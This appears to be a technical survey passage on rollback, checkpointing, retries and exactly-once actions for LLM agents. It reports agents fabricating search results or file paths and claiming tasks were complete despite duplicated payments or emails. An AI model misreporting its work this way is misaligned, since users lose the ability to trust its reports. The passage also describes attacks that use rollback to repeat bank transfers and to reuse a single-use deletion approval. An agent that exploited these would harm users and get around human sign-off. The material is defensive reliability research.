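Keeping the whole context has the opposite problem, because the agent also keeps any false belief that led to the mistake. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) gives the example of an agent managing cloud servers that wrongly concludes from a brief network fault that a database has crashed, and shuts down the database's container. If an operator restores the container but not the agent's context, the agent still believes the database has crashed and shuts it down again. The proposed remedy is to record which beliefs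 depend on which others, so that the harness can delete the false one and everything that followed from it, though something must first identify the false belief.

A mistake can mislead a model even when it is clearly labelled as one. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models incorrect solutions to maths, science, coding and puzzle problems and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Performance typically fell by 10–20%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect, and in a number puzzle their new answers still resembled the wrong ones. Stronger models were less affected. GPT-5 lost at most about six percentage points on the maths problems, and nothing on one set.

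Planarian keeps the agent's context after a rollback. Guo and colleagues restore only the environment, so the agent still knows what it tried, and give it a description of the restored state. Other systems cut the context back to the checkpoint and add a short note. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agent memory, found only 27 with any form of rollback.

### How AgentRewind works

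*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores files and context together and carries a note across the rollback. The agent itself decides when to go back and how far.

1. AgentRewind logs every model call and tool call, and after each one it commits the workspace files to a private git repository. A checkpoint consists of the context at a model call and the files at that moment.
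2. When the agent thinks it is stuck, it calls a tool that lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what it did and which files changed after each.
3. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about the failed attempt, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong and what to try instead.
4. AgentRewind stops the agent and restores the files. It reverses edits, brings back deleted files and removes new ones.
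5. It rebuilds the context from the log without rerunning any commands, so it cannot send an email or a payment a second time.
6. It adds the notes from all rewinds so far to the restored context, and the agent continues from there.

AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace. It cannot undo network requests or changes to outside services, and it does not restore programs running elsewhere. If the workspace is a git repository, a rewind restores its files but not its git history.

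### Testing AgentRewind

Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, which the agent cannot see in full. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that fails. The agent can then try again, but the run ends after five consecutive failures on the same requirement.

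The requirements can conflict if the agent works in the wrong order. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a repository's history and recover work from branches that someone deleted. Removing the passwords also purges commits that no branch points to, so an agent that removes them first permanently deletes the work it was supposed to recover.

The researchers compared four ways of responding to a failed check and ran each three times.

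| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Restart with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind gained 25.6 percentage points over continuing, but only 9.8 over restarting. With GPT-5.4 mini, its lead over restarting in completed tasks was not statistically significant. The two methods also differed in their notes, not just in the choice of checkpoint. A program compiled the restart notes from the failed checks, whereas AgentRewind's agent wrote its own. AgentRewind's advantage over the best alternative was small on short tasks and much larger on medium and long ones, as the earlier comparison of restarting and resuming would suggest.

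MettleBench probably favours rewinding. Its designers required every task to be one that an agent would fail if it ignored the dependencies between requirements, and many tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo. Rewinding helped less on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. AgentRewind completed 74 of them (83.1%) and continuing completed 70 (78.7%), while restarting did worse than continuing and completed 63 (70.8%).

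A more direct test began with 50 runs that had already failed. Two agents received identical copies of each failed state, along with a record of the failure and a request to try something different. One continued from that state, and the other could rewind. The agents that continued completed 8% of the tasks, and those that could rewind completed 30%.

Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-5.4.

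| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note from the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Never rewinding gave 62.2%, and two of the incomplete versions did worse. If the harness restores the context but not the files, the agent loses its record of changes that are still on the disk. Without a note, the agent returns to the point where it made its mistake with no record of having made it.

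One task shows how the strategies differ. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and build a catalogue of image files in the FITS format. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged.

- The agent that continued repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It later made new malformed files, but they did not match the originals. It met nine of the ten requirements.
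- The agent that restarted got the original files back each time but lost its repairs to the library. After 26 restarts it had met eight requirements.
- The agent with AgentRewind also used the wrong setting. It then returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, which restored the six files and kept the repairs. Its note warned about the setting, and it met all ten requirements.

In all these tests, an outside program checked the agent's work and told it that something was wrong and roughly what. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on such checks to identify a stalled run. In ordinary work, an agent might never rewind after an error that no check catches. The agents that Hu and colleagues tested noticed fewer than half of the errors they inherited, so AgentRewind's success rates may be much lower where nobody has written checks.

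### Rollback-induced reflection

Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), a system by Yu and colleagues, uses the same language model in several separate roles, so the agent does not decide alone where to roll back and what to remember.

A reviewer decides when to roll back. It examines the run whenever the agent asks for a rollback, and otherwise every four to eight steps. If it lets the run continue, it rates the urgency of the next review, ρ, from 0 to 1, and that review comes 4 + 4(1 − ρ) steps later. The reviewer first looks for a simple obstacle, such as the agent being in the wrong room. It orders a rollback if the agent is going in circles or no longer learning anything.

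A selector chooses the checkpoint in two stages. It first narrows the run down to a short range of steps likely to contain the cause. Within that range, it looks for the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle is absent, which keeps as much good work as possible. (A later section discusses a rule that returns to the earliest conflict instead.)

The system keeps four things in memory outside the checkpoints: the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the latest one failed. It leaves out the agent's current location and possessions because the restored checkpoint already contains them. It records achievements as history, such as "an earlier attempt found the key in the drawer", because "the agent has the key" may no longer be true after a rollback. Each explanation of a failure has to include the conditions under which the action failed, since otherwise it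 would discourage the agent from trying the action in conditions where it would work.

In a simulated household, an agent had to put a soap bottle on a toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. RIR returned it to a point before it picked up the spray bottle. The memory still listed the contents of the three cabinets the agent had searched, so it went to the countertop and found the soap.

Yu and colleagues tested RIR with three models on household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and research questions that require web searches and other tools (GAIA). RIR's average success rate was 47.0% with Qwen3-14B, 69.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and 76.5% with Qwen3.8-27B, 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the best alternative in the main comparison. RIR lost in one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. On GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, it solved 50.7% of tasks, compared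 with 52.6% for Reflexion, which restarts after a failure with a written reflection.

The results on ScienceWorld separate the effect of rollback from that of memory.

| Version | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 31.4% | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Memory without rollback | 34.0% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Rollback without memory | 35.4% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Full RIR | 36.7% | 76.8% | 79.7% |

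In the RIR tests, rollback and memory each helped a little, and the combination worked best. Neither did harm alone, unlike in two of the AgentRewind tests. One likely reason is that the RIR version without rollback also left the context in place, so the agent still knew what it had done.

Rolling back to a badly chosen checkpoint can be worse than not rolling back at all. With Qwen3.8-27B, the version that never rolled back did better than both a version that kept its memory but always returned to the start, which solved 71.6% of tasks, and one that chose a checkpoint in a single stage, which solved 72.0%. Yu and colleagues prove that a system that can return to any checkpoint can do at least as well as one that can only restart, but the proof assumes the best possible choices, and a language model may choose badly.

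More frequent intervention did not help either. With DeepSeek-V3, reviewing at fixed intervals as well as on request led to more rollbacks than full RIR, but the agent solved only 69.0% of tasks.

A rollback can fix an error that nobody has understood. In one science task, the agent tried to pick up a battery that was in another room. The simulator returned an error for an unrecognised command, so the agent blamed the wording. RIR then rolled back for an unrelated reason, which put the agent in the same room as the battery, and the identical command worked.

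A wrong diagnosis can also persist through every rollback. In another household task, the agent had to clean a cloth but picked up a hand towel first. It could hold only one object, so every time it tried to take the cloth, it got the message "Nothing happens." The memory recorded that the agent could not interact with the cloth. The first three rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was already holding the towel. The fourth went back to the start, when its hand was empty, but the agent immediately picked up the towel again, and its memory still led it to avoid the cloth. Six of the nine rollbacks went to the same checkpoint. The selector could see how often it had used each checkpoint. This count was meant to discourage repeats, but the selector sometimes took a high count as a reason to choose a checkpoint again.

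In a third case, the memory was too vague to be useful. An agent had a recipe for red paper, which was to mix paper with red paint. The repeated advice in its notes was to find the correct name or method for handling the paper. Over 14 rollbacks, the agent made 39 attempts to look at or pick up the paper and never tried the command "mix".

### Replaying actions and reopening web pages

*Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents GA-Rollback, which restores the environment in a simpler way. An assistant model reviews each action. If it finds a mistake, the harness resets the environment and replays the actions before the mistake. The agent then tries again with the assistant's explanation in its context. Replay works in a simulator, but on live systems it would resend any earlier emails.

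To avoid unnecessary rollbacks, GA-Rollback ignores feedback that the assistant model gives a low probability, limits how far and how often the agent can go back, and, in household tasks, waits until the agent has taken six steps. Waiting raised the success rate on those tasks by 4 to 8 percentage points, because early exploration can look like a mistake.

With Qwen2.5-14B, GA-Rollback raised success on a simulated shopping site from 34.0% to 41.2%, but used about six times as many tokens. Reflexion reached 39.6% with about a fifth of GA-Rollback's tokens, and the two methods together reached 45.2%. Yu and colleagues later found that, with stronger models, GA-Rollback did worse than an agent with no recovery method. Across their three benchmarks, GA-Rollback averaged 47.7% with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 62.9% for the agent without recovery, and 70.0% with Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 71.9%.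 On ScienceWorld, it rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for RIR.

*Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes WebRollback, a rollback method for agents that browse websites. After each action, a critic decides whether to go back. If so, a separate module picks an earlier page and the browser reopens its address. In tests on live websites with two models, this raised full task success by 2.3 to 6.2 percentage points. It also did better than a search method that jumps to the most promising page after each step, and it switched pages less often. However, reopening an address does not undo what the agent did on the site, such as placing an order.

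| System | Who decides to go back | Who picks the checkpoint | How it restores the environment | What it adds to the restored context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-Rollback | Assistant model | Assistant model, within a limit | Resets it and replays earlier actions | Explanation of the mistake |
| WebRollback | Critic | Separate module | Reopens an earlier page | No separate memory |
| AgentRewind | The agent | The agent | Restores saved files | The agent's notes |
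| RIR | Reviewer, sometimes at the agent's request | Selector, in two stages | Replays actions or restores saved files | Four-part memory |

### When an exact restore is the wrong starting point

All four studies judge a recovery mainly by whether the task succeeds afterwards. Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* that a task's success can hide a bad recovery decision. Suppose an agent saves an approved document as checkpoint A, then saves an experimental edit as checkpoint B. B fails a required check, and soon afterwards a tool crashes. A harness that always loads the newest checkpoint restores B perfectly. The agent may then repair the document, and the final version won't show that it started from a rejected draft.

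Zhang and Liu therefore separate saved states from states that are fit for reuse, and set out four requirements for a recovery system:

1. It must not assume that a state is suitable just because it exists or is recent.
2. It must choose a permitted combination of starting state and next action, or decide not to continue automatically.
3. It must carry out exactly that decision.
4. It must keep the evidence behind the decision and limit the number of recovery attempts.

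A suitable state can become unsuitable if an approval expires or new information contradicts it. The next action needs its own check. If a payment request timed out, the document at checkpoint A may still be fine, but repeating the request could pay twice.

In one test, a language model rewrote approved documents so that they broke a rule, for example by leaving out a required citation. This produced 20 pairs of checkpoints, each with a good one and a newer bad one. A harness that loaded the newest checkpoint selected the bad one every time, while one that followed the recorded approvals always selected the good one. Both restored the files from their selected checkpoints exactly, and after a language model made repairs, all 40 final documents passed the check.

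Another test checked whether the system stopped when it should. The rules required it to continue in 12 runs and to stop in 24, because the evidence for every checkpoint had expired or because an earlier action might still have had an effect outside the system. It made the right decision in all 36 runs.

The perfect scores are weak evidence of how well a system would judge real checkpoints, because the researchers supplied the rules and the facts. Starting from the bad checkpoint did no visible harm in the document test, but it could do harm when the final check is incomplete. If an agent starts from the database with the stripped postcodes and adds zeros until each one has five digits, the table will pass a length check, but any foreign postcode that should have four digits will now be wrong. The agent would not have changed that postcode if it had started from the last good checkpoint.

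## Why retries after a rollback often fail again

After a rollback, the agent retries the step it got wrong, and its chance of success depends largely on what caused the error. In the customer-database example, if the conversion script fails at step 40 because the database connection drops, running it again will probably work. But if the agent wrote a script that treats postcodes as numbers, it may well write the same script again from the restored checkpoint.

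### Faults that disappear on a retry

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) described this difference with two terms that programmers still use. A Bohrbug comes back every time the program runs again, while a Heisenbug usually disappears because it depends on conditions that rarely repeat, such as the exact timing of two processes.

At Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, Gray studied software that ran as pairs of processes. When one process detected a fault and stopped, its partner retried the operation. In the error logs of several dozen systems, the partner also failed in only one of 132 cases. Gray also cites a study of the MVS operating system, where recovery routines kept the system running after 76% of the software faults they handled.

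Gray's explanation was that testing removes most Bohrbugs before release, because they are easy to reproduce, and leaves mainly Heisenbugs. But an agent writes a new plan and new scripts for each task, and because these are untested, they may contain mistakes that a few weeks of testing would have exposed. One in 132 is therefore far too low an estimate of how often an agent's errors recur.

Agents also differ from ordinary programs because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a retry from an identical checkpoint can turn out differently even if nothing else has changed. Many of an agent's errors fall somewhere between Heisenbugs and Bohrbugs.

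### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers have also tried to get around recurring faults by having several people write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on the output. This method, N-version programming, works best when the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

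The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them gave the right output more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. Given how often each program failed, this would have happened about 127 times if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

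Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the experiment.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. The shared failures occurred across languages and agents, and many came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

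Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, which means the other 5,452 failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than a single program. Voting did not help on average in those groups because two of the three programs shared a bug. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

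### The mathematics of unequal errors

Let p be the chance that a retry fixes a particular error, and r the number of retries. If p is the same for every error and retries are independent, the harness fixes an error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) uses this formula for agents that retry failed steps. At p = 0.5, five retries would fix 96.9% of errors.

In practice p varies from one error to the next, and the share of errors fixed is

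1 − E[(1 − p)^r]

where E means the average over all errors. This is not the same as putting the mean p̄ into the simple formula, which gives 1 − (1 − p̄)^r. For more than one retry, the simple formula is always too optimistic if p varies.

Suppose a retry works 90% of the time on half of all errors (the easy ones) and 10% of the time on the other half (the hard ones). The mean is still 50%, but five retries now fix only 70.5% of errors. The first retry fixes most of the easy errors, so nine in ten of the remaining errors are hard, and the second retry has only an 18% chance of success.

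A more realistic model lets p take any value between 0 and 1. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). The share of errors still unfixed after r retries is then

E[(1 − p)^r] = Γ(a + b)Γ(b + r) / (Γ(b)Γ(a + b + r)) ≈ (Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)) · r^(−a) for large r

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives an equivalent result for repeated attempts at a set of problems. The unfixed share falls as a power of r, far more slowly than the chance that any single error remains unfixed, which falls exponentially. This is because, after many retries, most of the remaining errors have p below roughly 1/r, and the share of all errors with p that low is proportional to r^(−a). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that any distribution with this shape near zero produces the same power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues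 (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, under mild conditions, only such distributions do.

Some errors may recur however often the agent tries. If a share h of errors has p = 0, each step fails for good with a probability of at least hε, and even unlimited retries cannot raise the success rate of the task above

(1 − hε)^n

With h = 0.3, the limit for the 100-step example is 0.994^100, or about 55%. For the task to succeed 90% of the time, at most about one error in 19 can be of this kind.

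The table compares three cases in which the first retry fixes 35% of errors on average, assuming the harness detects every error immediately. In the middle column, p follows a Beta distribution with a = 0.35 and b = 0.65.

| Retries allowed per error | Every error has p = 0.35 | p varies (Beta distribution) | 30% of errors always recur; p = 0.5 for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
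| 1 | 27.0% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 57.7% | 38.6% | 45.9% |
| 10 | 97.3% | 52.7% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 75.0% | 54.8% |

An engineer who measured only the first retry could not tell these cases apart, and would probably expect the results in the first column. The last two columns are still close after ten retries, so a harness that stops there cannot distinguish a very hard error from an impossible one. In the Beta case, more retries keep helping, but halving the number of unfixed errors takes about seven times as many retries.

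### Repeated attempts by language models

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. They ran an agent 250 times on each of the 300 software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs on the first attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of fixing any bug, 18 attempts would have fixed more than 95% of them. On programming-contest problems, the small Pythia models solved none in 10,000 attempts.

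These models are now old, and a current agent would do much better on the same bugs, but the shape of the curve is a more lasting result. Schaeffer and colleagues checked it on 128 maths problems and found that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. The average failure rate fell much more slowly because a few problems had tiny chances of success.

Extra attempts also help only if there is a way to identify a correct one. In Brown and colleagues' tests on maths problems, Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4% in 10,000. Majority voting or a scoring model selected a right answer only about 41% of the time, and increasing the attempts from 100 to 10,000 improved that by less than a percentage point.

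*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined models that keep trying until their code passes a set of tests, and checked the passing code with stricter tests. Weaker models more often produced code that passed the first tests but was wrong, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts themselves were free. If the penalty was high enough, it was best for a weak model not to try at all.

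This happens because a false pass is most likely for the errors that take many retries. The verifier from the earlier example passes 10% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. When p = 0.9, a retry that passes is right 98.8% of the time, but when p = 0.01, it is right only 8.8% of the time. For an error that always recurs, more retries only give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong result.

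### The same mistake again

More recent studies measure how often models repeat the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked two sizes of the Qwen3 model each question eight times, with reasoning switched on and off, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to a question were identical. For the smaller model, this chance was 77% with reasoning and 65% without on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. On AIME, a maths competition with many possible answers, it was 26% with reasoning and 14% without. Reasoning raised the chance in all ten comparisons.

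Reasoning also cut the share of questions that the models usually got wrong from 36.9% to 13.6%, so this result doesn't make it harmful. A high figure for repeated errors concerns only answers that are already wrong, so it doesn't mean that retries will fail. The danger is that the harness may treat repetition as a sign of correctness. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls errors "self-consistent" when a model repeats the same wrong answer in all 15 further samples. Althoubi notes that a detector based on disagreement between samples did worse than chance on these errors.

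Such errors do not depend on one person's set-up. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people ran GPT-4.1 on questions from GPQA. In 28% of cases, the model was confidently wrong for everyone who tried the question, although a few questions may have been ambiguous or had a wrong answer key.

Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if both are generally accurate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. On questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

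Evidence on agents is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When the two agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks where at least one did. The handoff itself could explain some of this overlap, but giving the second agent a different model reduced it.

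*Memphis* (2026) reports on an agent called Sol in a simulated job that involved finding lights and stands. In three rounds of trials, Sol made the same mistake whenever it started from the same conditions. It left the wiring too late in one set-up, gave up looking for lights in another and improvised unsuitable stands in a third. In an earlier simulator with different code, 14 of 16 trials also failed because of improvised stands.

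*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests whether an error will recur by running the agent on new tasks that differ in their details but leave room for the same mistake. If the mistake appears in a large enough share of them, the agent's behaviour is probably at fault. If it never appears, something about the original task probably caused it.

### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

The study by Wang and colleagues is the closest look at what would happen if failed agents went back and tried again. It covers 95 runs from two public collections, in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote programs. A separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's model, read each run from start to finish and filled in 38 fields, such as where the fault began, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it, and whether restoring the agent's own state would have been enough. For every answer about a step, Claude had to cite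 a place in the log.

The researchers revised the instructions after a pilot with 20 runs and left out seven very long logs. They do not report how well Claude's labels agree with human ones, but 88 of the runs already had a human label for the decisive mistake, which allows a partial check. Claude placed the origin of the fault at the same step as the human label in 40 of these runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. An earlier origin can fit the human label, since a plan may contain a wrong assumption several steps before an agent acts on it.

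| Claude's assessment | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem | 29 |
| Some response followed, usually a retry or a new plan | 34 |
| The response completely removed the faulty state | 0 |
| Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough | 35 |
| The fault was in the plan, task description or stopping rule, so a restored agent would repeat it | 56 |
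| A second, independent fault also led to the failure | 34 |

In the 88 runs with human labels, the median fault began 18% of the way through the run, so a checkpoint from the halfway point would usually already include the fault. In 40 of the 95 runs, the fault began when an agent with adequate information made a wrong decision. In 25, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a file path.

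Evidence against an error appeared in 72% of runs, but agents mostly ignored it. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically chose a new action but kept the false belief behind the old action, so the problem recurred in another form.

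Reading the 56 runs as h = 56/95 would be wrong because the sample contains only failed runs. It leaves out all the errors that agents repaired, so the true share of recurring errors must be lower. A restored agent might also choose a different plan by chance. On the other hand, the 34 runs with a second fault might have failed even after a successful retry. The study also cannot show how agents recover from damage to outside systems, because in 92 of the runs no agent changed an outside system.

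### What to change before trying again

A plain retry is the right response to a dropped connection. When an error recurs, the harness has to change something that contributed to it before retrying.

Often the agent needs new information before it retries. In the postcode example, the harness could show it a few original postcodes next to the converted ones. Claude judged that an independent reviewer who read the ignored evidence could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 runs. It listed checkpoints as a control that would have both detected and reached the error in only one run, because checkpoints don't look for errors. These are judgements about logs, but the AgentRewind experiments support them, since the agent did much worse after a rollback if it had no note about what went wrong.

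New information does not always keep an agent from failing in a similar way later. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports a run of 500 tasks in which an agent received lessons after its failures. Of its 142 failures, 115 were followed by at least one similar failure. There was no comparison run without lessons, so the lessons may still have prevented some failures.

Changing the model can help if the harness has a good check. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a harness that could recognise a right answer would gain a lot by trying the models one after another. Majority voting did worse than the best single model, with 84.3% of questions right compared with 90.5%. The second model may not need to come from a different vendor, since Bhardwaj and colleagues found that this brought no further benefit once the models differed.

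When the plan is at fault, the agent has to return to a point before it made the plan and drop the faulty assumption. An agent that restarts from step 39 and writes its script in another programming language may still treat postcodes as numbers. A plan that copies the postcode column as text avoids the problem. Slightly rewording the prompt is probably not enough. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce shared faults.

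Sometimes the instructions have to change before a retry can work. In ten of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the other agents never saw the real question, and retrying their work could not fix that. Retrying also can't resolve an ambiguous instruction, such as a request to "clean up" a table without saying which records to keep. In these cases, the harness has to correct the instructions or ask the user.

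The Beta model gives a rough rule for when to stop repeating the same attempt. After r failed retries, the chance that the next one works is a/(a + b + r). With the values from the table, that is 35% for the first retry, 17.5% after one failed retry and 11.7% after two. If a different model would fix 15% of the remaining errors for the same cost, the harness should switch to it after the second failed retry.

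## The output commit problem for actions that leave the sandbox

A rollback can restore files and context, but it cannot bring back a message that has left the system. Before sending a message, the system has to be sure that it will never need to roll back to a point before the message was sent. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) gives the examples of a printer, which cannot remove a character from the page, and a cash machine, which cannot take back the money it has dispensed.

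### Why a reproducible state is not enough

If a program can fail only by crashing, the state that produced each message only has to be reproducible. Suppose a cash machine pays out £100 and the bank's computer then crashes. If the computer restarts from a checkpoint taken before the withdrawal and has no record of what followed, the customer keeps the cash and the account still shows the old balance. The bank can avoid this by saving a checkpoint before every payout, or by logging each event that might turn out differently a second time, such as an incoming message, and replaying the log from the last checkpoint. Elnozahy and colleagues consider logging better for programs that often deal with the outside world, because a program rerun from a checkpoint without a log may behave differently.

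The model's response is the least predictable event for an agent. A harness that logs each response before acting on it can rebuild the agent's context exactly, as AgentRewind does. But an exact replay also reproduces every mistake. The survey leaves out silent errors, which are the main problem with agents.

In *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) found a similar conflict in ordinary software. To hide a failure from the user, a program has to save its work before showing any output, but to recover, it also has to discard whatever would make it fail again. For more than 90% of the application faults they studied, a program could not do both.

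An agent's state therefore has to be correct as well as reproducible, so something has to verify it before release. In the 100-step example, if the agent sends an email after 50 unchecked steps, its state contains an error in 64% of runs. The verifier from the earlier example, which passes 10% of errors and rejects 5% of correct work, reduces this to about 15.5% of the emails that go out.

### Sending the same request twice

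Restoring a checkpoint can make an agent repeat an action, just as starting from scratch can. If the customer-database agent crashes after sending its emails but before the next checkpoint, the restored context has no record of them. Putting the work inside a database transaction does not help. As *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out, cancelling a transaction undoes its changes to internal records but not the emails and payments issued during it.

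A lost reply causes the same problem without any rollback. If a payment request times out, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request:

1. Before the first attempt, the client creates a unique key for the operation and saves it.
2. The client sends the key with the request.
3. The service carries out the request and stores the result under that key.
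4. If no reply arrives, the client sends the same request with the same key.
5. The service finds the key and returns the stored result without acting again.

Many services do not accept idempotency keys. The harness can then check whether the action took effect before it retries, but Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this cannot always work. Suppose a request times out, either because the network lost it or because it is still on its way. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent cannot tell the two cases apart, because in both it sees a timeout and then no trace of the action. To finish the task when the request was lost, the agent has to resend at some point. It will then also resend when the request is only delayed, and if the original arrives after that, the service acts twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

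Li measured how often agents duplicate an action in 25,930 runs with nine recent models and six simulated services. When an action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the strongest models, told to act exactly once, duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in transit, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the duplication rate was 74%. The choice of harness made little difference. Letting every write operation accept a key cut the overall rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%, and the agents used the keys in 98% of runs without any other change. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent left out the key at first or changed it when retrying. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a user relying on its report would not have known about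 the duplicate.

### Why keys fail after a rollback

An agent that retries within a single run still has the key in its context, but a restored agent may not. Zheng, Yang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number, and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt, and the service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent generates a new reference number, the bank treats the request as a new payment, and Bob receives a second $500. He can repeat the attack after every restore.

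The researchers tested this with Claude Code's restore function, the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank that rejects repeated reference numbers. All ten runs with a restore produced a second payment, and none of the ten without one did. A second request was expected because the checkpoint was just before the transfer, but the bank's duplicate detection missed it every time. An ordinary program restored to the same state usually sends the same request again, but a language model may word it differently even with its randomness turned off, because of small rounding differences in the hardware.

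Zheng, Yang and colleagues also looked at 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all of them, including resent emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n. None of the frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Bug reports show that the problem is widespread but not how often it happens.

A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager issues a single-use token for deleting one customer's data, and the agent uses it. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The deletion goes through if the server checks that the token is genuine but not whether it has been used. The researchers tried this twice, and it worked both times. It failed when the server kept a list of used tokens.

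The harness can do better by creating the keys itself and storing them in a log that rollback doesn't change. It then has to decide whether a request made after a restore repeats an earlier operation. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period, so retries of a single call get the same key. But if a restored agent rewords an email, or the next time period has begun, the key changes and the email can be sent twice.

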